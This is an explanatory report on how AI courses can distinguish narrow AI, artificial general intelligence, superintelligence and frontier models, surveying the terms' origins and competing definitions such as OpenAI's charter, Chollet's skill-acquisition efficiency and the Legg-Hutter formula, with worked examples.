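# Why AI courses should distinguish AGI, superintelligence, narrow AI and frontier models

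## What each of the four terms measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers any machine that performs tasks that typically require human intelligence, from filtering spam to writing essays. Four terms classify AI systems by ability. A narrow AI system performs one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a system far better than the best humans in virtually all domains. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Narrow systems are widespread, and several companies sell frontier models. Experts disagree about whether AGI exists yet, and nobody has built a superintelligence.

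People mix up the terms in everyday use, and specialists sometimes do too. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, notes that writers often use "frontier AI" interchangeably with "generative AI" (AI that creates new content) and "foundation model" (a model that learns from broad data and adapts to many uses).

Speaking to the United Nations General Assembly about the AI race in September 2026, President Trump began with whoever wins AI and then corrected himself: "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." The phrase could describe three different races, and a government that planned for one could easily lose the other two. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, took the remark as a proposal to rename frontier AI. On that reading, the winner is whoever has the best models this month, and the lead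 can change with the next release. If "super intelligence" is instead a new name for AI as a whole, the contest includes spam filters and warehouse software, and a country might win it by using ordinary tools across its economy. If the president meant superintelligence as researchers use the word, the prize is a machine that does not exist.

### Some basic vocabulary

A model is a computer program that takes an input and returns an output, such as a prediction, a classification or a paragraph. To build most current models, programmers set up a network of connected units, feed it examples, and let a training procedure adjust the strengths of the connections whenever the output is wrong, instead of writing each rule themselves. A large language model (LLM) is a model that has learned from large amounts of text and can write, translate or summarise. People normally use a system, which is one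 or more models plus the chat window, filters and tools around them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The term describes how much a system does on its own, which is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives autonomy its own scale because the owner of a very capable system may still choose to let it act only when somebody asks.

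A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A high score is evidence that a system can do those tasks and perhaps similar ones. That evidence is weaker if the questions were in the system's training data.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The number is so large that people write it as a power of ten, such as 10^25 (ten trillion trillion). Compute is an input, and the same amount produces a more capable model each year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance have fallen about threefold a year, possibly faster. At that rate, a result that took 10^25 operations would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. So compute is a fair way to compare two models only if they are about the same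 age.

A tiered course teaches one subject at several levels, here introductory, intermediate and specialist. Many students stop after the introductory tier and keep the definitions they learned there. Those definitions can be rough, but later tiers must be able to refine them without contradicting them.

### Breadth, level and rank

The four terms measure three properties of a system, which this report calls breadth, level of performance and rank. Breadth is how many kinds of task the system can do, and level of performance is how well it does them. Rank is where it stands among the systems of its date, or against a legal threshold.

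| Term | Working definition | Question behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A system that works on one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them | Breadth: how many kinds of task? |
| AGI | A system with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks | Breadth and level together, with the bar at human ability |
| Superintelligence | A system far better than the best humans in virtually all domains | Breadth and level together, with the bar above every human |
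| Frontier model | A general-purpose model among the most capable at a given date, or one that meets a law's threshold for the label | Rank: how does it compare with other systems or with the threshold? |

Sources disagree more about AGI than about the other three terms. Bengio and colleagues require human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while Genewein and colleagues require only median human performance on most of them, and Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* notes that no test is generally accepted. Yet most of these definitions specify both a breadth of tasks and a level of performance. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, with versatility referring to breadth and proficiency to level.

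Breadth and level of ability vary independently. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser compares the pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. The early language models were barely articulate, but they were general, because a user could ask for a letter, a translation or a sum and get some kind of attempt at each. Making the calculator faster would not have enabled it to write letters, and the language models could improve enormously at the tasks they already attempted without adding any new kinds of task.

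Using a calculator in class as an example of superhuman narrow AI needs a caveat, because Morris and colleagues do not count calculator software as AI. Their own examples include Stockfish, which plays chess better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists.

The independence has a limit, which comes out once breadth has an exact definition. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some chosen standard of performance. Write *B(L)* for the share of all cognitive tasks that a system does at level *L* or better. Raising *L* can only shrink *B*. For the calculator, *B* is close to zero wherever the bar stands. For an early language model, *B* is large when *L* is "as well as an unskilled person" and collapses as *L* climbs towards "as well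 as a professional". In this notation:

- a narrow system has a tiny *B(L)* at every *L*, even the lowest;
- an AGI has a *B(L)* that covers most tasks when *L* is ordinary human ability;
- a superintelligence has a *B(L)* close to 1 when *L* is far above the best humans.

The formula depends on its list of tasks, *L*, and Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. But it does explain some disagreements that otherwise look like stubbornness. Chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code about as well as a competent adult and did most other things worse. Morris and colleagues therefore classify them twice, as general systems of the weakest grade and as competent narrow systems for the few tasks they did well. Both classifications are right, each for its own *L*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, sets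 a low threshold and concludes that AGI arrived with language models. Morris and colleagues object that a model that writes code but can't be relied on to get it right has breadth without enough performance. The two sides could both be right about what the models can do and still disagree about whether that is enough for AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, named no definition, test or threshold when he announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Listeners therefore have to guess which *L* he meant.

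Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the Morris scheme divides breadth into only two categories, narrow and general. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades the generality of agents in steps, one of which is success across domains that require different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. Grading seems right, because an assistant that writes, tests and documents software handles far more kinds of task than a chess engine and far fewer than an office worker. Calling it either narrow or general hides that difference. An introductory course can still use two categories, as long as it doesn't present the line between them as a natural one.

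### Why one ladder misleads

The usual picture of AI has three levels, with narrow AI at the bottom, general AI above it and superintelligence at the top. This picture is common in both public speech and academic writing. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens by quoting Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, who promised AGI "very, very soon" and superintelligence after that at a White House press conference in January 2025. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces narrow, general and super as "three levels of capability".

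Ranking AI systems on a single scale is partly justified. A superintelligence would exceed the usual tests for AGI, because anything far better than the best humans at virtually everything is also at least as good as an ordinary human at most things. There is also a respectable theory that places every system on one line. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score as a reference point. It defines intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. This gives each system a single number, so ranking them is trivial.

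Going from narrow AI to AGI is a change in breadth, while going from AGI to superintelligence is a change in level of ability. A ladder that ranks all three in a single order has no place for a system that is broad but mediocre. O'Neill and colleagues define narrow AI as a system that performs a single function at human level or better. Following what they say most experts argue, they put ChatGPT in this category, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Yet in the next paragraph of the same box, they describe ChatGPT as excelling at reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge while doing poorly at long-term memory storage and speed, which covers more than a single function. They seem to have classified ChatGPT as narrow because they did not think it qualified as AGI and the ladder had no other category for it.

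The ladder also ranks AlphaFold below any chatbot that counts as general, even though AlphaFold is better at predicting protein structures. And it suggests that narrow systems become general as they improve, but a chess engine can get stronger and still only play chess.

Higher up the scale, measurement is difficult because real systems have jagged profiles, very strong in some areas and weak in others. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter by Anthony Aguirre, gives two reasons to distrust the phrase "human level". People differ so much at any given kind of mental work that no single level is the human one. And abilities that tend to go together in people may not go together in machines, so an AI will be far beyond us in some respects and well behind in others. An average hides this unevenness. A system that scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning has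 the same mean as one that scores 60 in both, though an employer would not confuse them. Genewein and colleagues accept that profiles on concrete tasks may well be jagged, and use the Legg-Hutter score as a way of thinking, not as a literal measurement.

They also conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models already surpass people in many respects and lack only sufficient generality. That complicates the picture of AGI as a distinct stage before superintelligence, since much of the remaining progress would consist of weak areas catching up. This may be one reason why the two terms have begun to merge. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI.

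"Frontier model" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, because the label depends on what other developers have built. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) contrasts "frontier AI", which is relative to existing capabilities, with "general-purpose AI", which emphasizes how general a model is. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but had stopped being one by the time GPT-5 came out in 2025, though it had not become less capable. On a scale of progress towards AGI that O'Neill and colleagues cite, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

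Definitions of frontier models differ over which models count. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) limits the term to the largest and most capable general-purpose or foundation models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes models that lead a specialised domain. It sets no fixed threshold for training compute, and adds that the boundary shifts with a system's tools and permissions as well as with technical progress. A statute can set a numerical threshold, in which case a model may still legally count as a frontier model after it is no longer among the most capable.

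None of these versions requires human-level ability. The best general-purpose model of any year is a frontier model, even if it looks poor ten years later. The first AGI would presumably also be a frontier model when released, and it would still be an AGI after better systems had replaced it at the frontier.

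## Narrow AI

For most of the history of AI, every working system did one task or a small family of tasks, so nobody needed the word "narrow". Researchers began to use it when some of them wanted a name for systems without that limit.

### Where the term came from

Researchers were building narrow AI before the term existed. Early researchers hoped to build machines that could think about anything, but by the 1970s they were reaching dead ends. According to American Heritage, they limited their goals and worked only on vision, on robots that could move responsively, or on "expert systems", which apply specialist knowledge to one kind of problem.

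In 1991 the inventor Ray Kurzweil told Computerworld magazine that AI systems could emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain". TechRadar quotes his examples: diagnosing a limited set of illnesses, playing chess, making one type of financial decision and guiding a missile towards a building. He added that such systems "become idiots again" outside their area of expertise.

By the early 2000s, Kurzweil was contrasting "narrow AI" with "strong AI". Ben Goertzel, then editing a book on broadly capable AI, disliked the term "strong AI". He gives two reasons in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. The natural opposite of strong is weak, and it seemed insulting to call existing systems weak when one of them, IBM's Deep Blue, was "a rather strong chess player". Philosophers also already used "strong AI" to mean something else. The book was published in 2005 as *Artificial General Intelligence*,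 a title that gave "narrow" an opposite that also described range.

The official vocabulary has since changed in the same way. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) has a clause headed "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI".

### Searle's "weak AI" is a different idea

The philosophical meaning comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example by letting researchers test hypotheses more precisely. "Strong AI" was the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. Both terms refer to views about computers, not types of computer. Searle had no objection to weak AI but set out to refute strong AI.

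Searle's argument is a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives certain others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He gets so good at this that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese.

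Searle's argument doesn't depend on how many tasks a machine can do. His main target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man who storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger. The program was narrow, but its admirers made the strong claim that it understood the stories. Even if a machine could do every job in an office, Searle would still deny that running its program gave it any understanding.

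Teaching material often merges narrow AI with weak AI. THWS's *Weak vs. strong AI*, an explainer from a German university of applied sciences, treats the two terms as synonyms and adds that such systems show no creativity. A student who learns this will think that the range of tasks a system can do determines whether it has a mind. ISO/IEC avoid this problem by defining narrow and general AI only by tasks. They also note in their standard that "knowledge" in an AI system does not imply understanding.

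### A definition and four test cases

A system is narrow if, once built, it performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. The same learning method can produce a spam filter for one customer and a fraud detector for another, but each product is narrow because it does only one job.

"However well" departs from some well-known definitions. In 2005 Kurzweil defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks, and O'Neill and colleagues also require human-level performance or better. Under these definitions, a spam filter that misses half the spam isn't narrow AI. It isn't general AI or superintelligence either, so it fits none of the three categories. The ISO/IEC standard has no such performance requirement and defines narrow AI as "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem".

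A spam filter is the easy case. It reads an email and returns a label, and it can do nothing else.

A chess engine takes a position and returns a move. It is as narrow as the filter, but it is not weak. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, is not good at chess by the standard of the best computers.

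AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, shows that a narrow system can be complex. Its developers needed training methods and a network design specific to one hard scientific problem. AlphaFold performs only that task, though it may look broader than a chess engine because its predictions are useful in so many parts of biology. A biologist can use a predicted structure to look for a drug, but AlphaFold does not carry out that search.

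A driving system is the least obvious of the four examples. It has to recognise pedestrians, predict what other cars will do, plan a route through them and steer, all in an endless variety of situations. These are several tasks, but they serve a single job and the system can't use them to do any other, so it belongs with narrow AI. ISO/IEC's wording fits this case well because it allows several tasks as long as they address one problem. Driving systems also show that narrow AI can be dangerous, since a mistake at speed can kill someone. Kurzweil's missile is an even clearer example because it does harm when it works as intended.

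### Are language models narrow?

A large language model is first trained on one task, predicting the next word of a text. The texts include recipes, court judgments, computer code and worked sums, and a model predicts them better if it has picked up something about cooking, law, programming and arithmetic. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions. The finished system can translate a letter, summarise a report and find the bug in a program. Since the definition counts what a system does once built, starting with a single training task does not make it narrow.

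A large language model that only produces text can still perform many tasks, just as an accountant who works entirely by email does. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a draft amendment to the standard, describes these models as supporting "a variety" of language tasks, including summarising, translation and classification. A chatbot built on one arguably fits the standard's 2022 definition of general AI, which requires only satisfactory performance across a broad range of tasks. However, the standard adds that people often use "AGI" in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform every task a human can.

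The best-known argument that language models are general came from two computer scientists, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Narrow systems perform a fixed set of tasks, which engineers chose in advance and trained them to do.
2. Models such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude perform competently even on new tasks that nobody trained them for.
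3. These models have many flaws. They invent citations, repeat biases from their training data and get simple sums wrong. But people have many of the same flaws, and fixing every one would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.
4. Generality is the key property of AGI, so the most important parts of AGI already exist.

They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

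The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within weeks in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He began by recalling that Marvin Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. The field's record of premature announcements is a reason for caution, but it does not show which of the four steps is wrong.

In 2023, the second step was probably the weakest. Language and reasoning are partly separate in people. Some patients who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic and play chess. If reasoning can survive without language, fluent language might also exist without much reasoning. We usually assume that someone who talks well about chemistry can think about chemistry, but this may not be true of a machine. This worry was serious when chatbots got simple sums wrong. O'Neill and colleagues report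 that AI systems now match or exceed the average person on PhD-level science questions, visual reasoning and competition mathematics. Fluency alone would not produce those results, so the worry has less force now.

A chatbot can also look general because users can type in any request, whether or not it can do the task well.

Even if both objections are correct, they show only that the chatbots of 2023 were not AGI. They do not show that the chatbots were narrow, because a system that does a hundred kinds of task unreliably is still very different from a system that does one.

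O'Neill and colleagues claim in a 2026 paper that most experts consider ChatGPT narrow. They cite no source for this, although they do cite one for those who disagree. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four faculty members at its San Diego campus have argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. Four people can't tell us what most experts think. But even if most experts deny that ChatGPT is AGI, it doesn't follow that they consider it narrow.

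Some definitions would make it correct to classify ChatGPT as narrow AI. The simplest is to call every system short of AGI narrow. ChatGPT would then be narrow for as long as it falls short of AGI, but so would a spam filter, and readers could no longer infer from the term what a system can do.

O'Neill and colleagues define narrow AI more specifically, as a system that is limited to a single function and lacks the human ability to adapt to new goals and contexts. The first condition does not fit current models. Kriuk (2026) observes in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that a single model can write poetry, summarise law, explain thermodynamics and debug code, often about as well as a competent human generalist. The second condition fits them better, because they do poorly at long-term memory storage, so a chatbot does not learn a job over several months as a new employee would. But a chatbot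 does adapt within a conversation when a user describes an unfamiliar task or gives a few examples, which a spam filter can't do. Poor memory is therefore a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT is AGI, but it does not justify putting ChatGPT in the same class as a spam filter.

### Two proposals to replace the narrow–general divide

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think researchers should stop aiming for generality. They argue that people are not general either. Evolution made us good at the tasks we needed for survival, and we think we are general because we can't see what we can't do.

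Goldfeder and colleagues also give technical reasons to specialise. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. Resources are also limited. If a developer divides a fixed amount of energy *E* equally among *n* tasks, each task gets *E/n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. Training one model on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them when they compete for its capacity, an effect called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold as evidence of what focusing on one problem can achieve, and doubt that an AI that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

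Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

That answer is fair, but it also weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' own case. The theorem covers all possible problems, including huge numbers with no useful pattern, which nobody needs an AI to solve. The tasks people care about overlap. Arithmetic helps with both accounting and physics, for example, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. Their goal is also broad. They want a Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence that could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at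 useful tasks beyond those. They would allow developers to build it by combining specialists, but the combination could look like one very general system to a user. So the argument supports using specialised parts, but gives little reason to settle for narrow AI as the final product.

Kriuk keeps the goal of generality but adds a class on the way to it, "adaptive" AI. The test is how much a system depends on human tuning. Engineers choose many settings, called hyperparameters, before they train a model, such as how large a correction to make after each error. A fully adaptive system would need no such choices for each new task and would still perform competitively across a diverse range of tasks. Kriuk scores this with an index:

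α = (1 − *h*/*h*max) × ρ

Here *h* is the number of settings people must choose for each task, *h*max is the number for a system that experts tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the hand-tuned system's. If the hand-tuned system needs 50 settings, and the new one needs 5 and performs 95% as well, α is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

The index measures something useful, because benchmark results rarely show the human work behind a model. But adaptivity is not a category between narrow and general AI. Kriuk's example of an adaptive system is narrow, since the program tunes itself to solve one class of equations and can do nothing else. Kriuk also accepts that a system can be general without being adaptive, and says that no system yet works without human-chosen settings. Language models most obviously need a category between narrow and general, and Kriuk considers them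 flexible but largely not adaptive, because people still have to write the prompts and choose how to retrain them.

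## Artificial general intelligence and its competing definitions

Under any definition, an AGI can do far more kinds of task than a chess engine. The definitions differ on which tasks count, how well a system has to do them, and whether it must be able to learn new ones. The same machine can therefore be an AGI under one definition and fall well short under another.

### From a nanotechnology conference to a company mission

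The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He warned that fully automated weapons production could start an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It had to be able to take over jobs such as running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle, but it did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

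Goertzel had not heard of Gubrud's paper when he and Cassio Pennachin were choosing a book title in about 2002. Their working title was "Real AI". In MIRI's 2013 interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he recalled dropping it as too edgy, since narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but liked the alternatives less. The small group of researchers who adopted the name soon had their own conferences, and Goertzel eventually met Gubrud at one.

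IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the book to 2007, the year on Springer's edition, while Goertzel remembers it as 2005. IBM also credits Goertzel with the term "narrow AI", but Goertzel says Kurzweil was already using it.

Goertzel liked that the name "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", which psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He also saw a weakness in the name, because no real system will ever be totally general.

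The goal of AGI set these researchers apart from colleagues who built specialised systems. Companies later made it a mission and a sales pitch. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (September 2026) that an OpenAI executive said the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of the year. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the executive had in mind.

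### Human-level ability on cognitive tasks

The most familiar definition compares a machine with people. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wants a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The word "cognitive" excludes physical skills, such as climbing stairs, so a system could qualify without them.

To turn a definition of AGI into a test, someone has to choose a list of tasks, a human standard and the share of tasks on which the system must reach that standard. If the list has 1,000 tasks and a system does 700 of them as well as the median person, it passes a test that requires median performance on most tasks, which is roughly what Genewein and colleagues require. It fails a test that requires human performance on all or almost all tasks, as Bengio and colleagues do.

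"Humans" is also ambiguous. If an AGI must do everything that any human can do, it has to match the best specialists in every field, including heart surgery, Finnish translation and bridge design. That is close to superintelligence. The requirement is much weaker if an AGI only has to match one ordinary person.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish definitions of AGI that require a system to do tasks straight away from those that require it to be able to learn them. They point out that people call human intelligence general both because an educated adult can already do many things and because a person can specialise in almost any trade. The two kinds of definition give different answers even for people, since a school leaver can't do most jobs but could learn many of them.

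### Economically valuable work

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the human-level definition in some ways and looser in others:

- "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to check every step.
- "Outperform" means that equalling people is not enough.
- "Most" allows the system to fail at a large minority of jobs.
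- "Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing as well as desk work, but presumably leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a parent.

The charter does not state how to measure "most". An economy might have 40 desk workers who each earn $100,000 and 60 manual workers who each earn $40,000. A system that outperformed all the desk workers but no manual workers would outperform humans at 62.5% of the work measured by wages, but only 40% measured by headcount. It could be an AGI by the first measure but not the second.

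This definition is attractive because it concerns something people would notice. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, proposed a similar test in 2005, saying that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. The drawback is that the standard changes over time. Once machines do a job cheaply, the price of that work falls and it makes up less of the economy, while people move into new kinds of work.

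Goldfeder and colleagues list the charter's definition twice in their table of failed definitions, once misattributing it to Morris and colleagues. They object that it calls a system general when it covers only paid work, and that nobody can assess it because the set of tasks keeps growing. The first objection is mostly about the name. The second is more serious, but an evaluator could address it by using the list of jobs as it stood on a stated date.

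OpenAI has described AGI in different ways. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* calls it "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. By August 2026, OpenAI's home page described it as "a system that can solve human-level problems", which, taken literally, would include a chess engine. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define the term. This looseness matters because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft came to depend on AGI.

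### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that the definitions based on performance measure the wrong thing. He illustrates this with chess, which nobody is born knowing how to play. A person who plays well must therefore have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A machine may play well without that ability. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but neither the program nor what its builders had learned about making it was much use beyond similar board games.

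Developers can increase a system's skill by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it more training data. Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores an enormous table of game situations and good moves, then looks up the closest match to each new situation. With unlimited data, it could beat people at any video game but would still be almost useless at anything unlike the situations in its table.

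Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", where "its" refers to the system. The measure has to take three things into account:

- *Priors* are what the system already knows before it starts to learn the task.
- *Experience* is the practice or data it gets.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the situations in the test differ from those it practised on.

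Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and each spend ten hours practicing a card game that neither they nor their developers have seen before. The first then wins 70% of its games and the second wins 40%. The first is more intelligent at this kind of task. If the second also reaches 70% after a hundred hours, it has the same skill as the first but needed ten times as much practice.

Chollet treats a trained program whose skills no longer change as a product of intelligence. He calls it a "skill program" and reserves "intelligent system" for whatever produced it. He would call a system general if it could handle entirely new tasks across the whole range of human experience, and he compares its efficiency with that of people.

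Chollet built a set of puzzles called ARC to test this idea. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the results, supports his distinction between skill and efficiency. It found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. However, that comparison is based on cost, while Chollet's definition concerns knowledge and practice, so a cheap system could still have needed a huge amount of training data.

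Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that this is all there is to intelligence but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. It is odd that the definition gives no credit for knowledge, since most patients would prefer a doctor who knows medicine to one who could learn it quickly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the separate concern that a test built around one type of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. This is a problem with the test more than the definition, and Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one.

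### The Legg–Hutter formula

Before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg worked with Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, animal or person. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", then define it mathematically.

They picture an agent interacting with an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns this over time and changes its guess.

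The formula adds up the agent's success in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
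- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so ten extra bits make an environment count about a thousand times less.

Legg and Hutter need weights because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, an intelligence test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

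A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. In the alternating game, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger one for sliding down. The third environment is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, with rewards scaled so that perfect play earns 1.

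| Environment | K | Weight | Chess engine | Short-sighted learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slide game | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.016** | **0.225** | **0.300** |

The short-sighted learner considers only the next reward, so it stays at the bottom of the slide. The planner looks one step further and climbs. The planner's total is 0.8/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.3, about nineteen times the chess engine's 1/64. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program.

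The ranking depends on the choice of "reference machine", the computer that runs the programs, because a program's length varies from one computer to another. The formula doesn't show this choice. Suppose someone picks a machine with the rules of chess built in, so that *K* is 1 for chess, 5 for the alternating game and 6 for the slide game. The chess engine then scores 0.5 and the planner about 0.04. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice can change the order. They expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but they have no complete solution.

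Nobody can compute Υ exactly, even after choosing a machine, because nobody can compute *K*. The length of any program that describes an environment is an upper limit on that environment's *K*. To prove that the program is the shortest, someone would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A tester could still estimate Υ by trying an agent in a random sample of environments.

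Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though they can never check for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all while following a pattern. The argument also holds for AGI, since developers can train a system to pass a known test.

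The weights are harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which is a rule for choosing between explanations. Showing that simple tasks should count for more requires a further argument. Legg and Hutter argue that their weights reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations. But someone who wants a machine to do medical research has little reason to care that it is good at simple button games.

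The formula also doesn't set a minimum score for general intelligence. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody can build because it is incomputable. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score, and suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The formula can therefore rank machines in principle, but can't show which of them have reached human level.

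Legg and Hutter's view of efficiency is closer to Chollet's than it looks, because an agent that uses data efficiently learns faster, earns more reward and so scores higher under their formula. But they give no extra credit for using less computing power, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

### A human-style profile of abilities

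The last family of definitions is based on the mental abilities behind people's performance. *A Definition of AGI* requires a machine to match a well-educated adult, and divides that standard into abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception. The approach comes from psychology, where, as Chollet explains, the main theories of human intelligence describe a hierarchy with specialised skills at the bottom, broader abilities in the middle and the g factor at the top.

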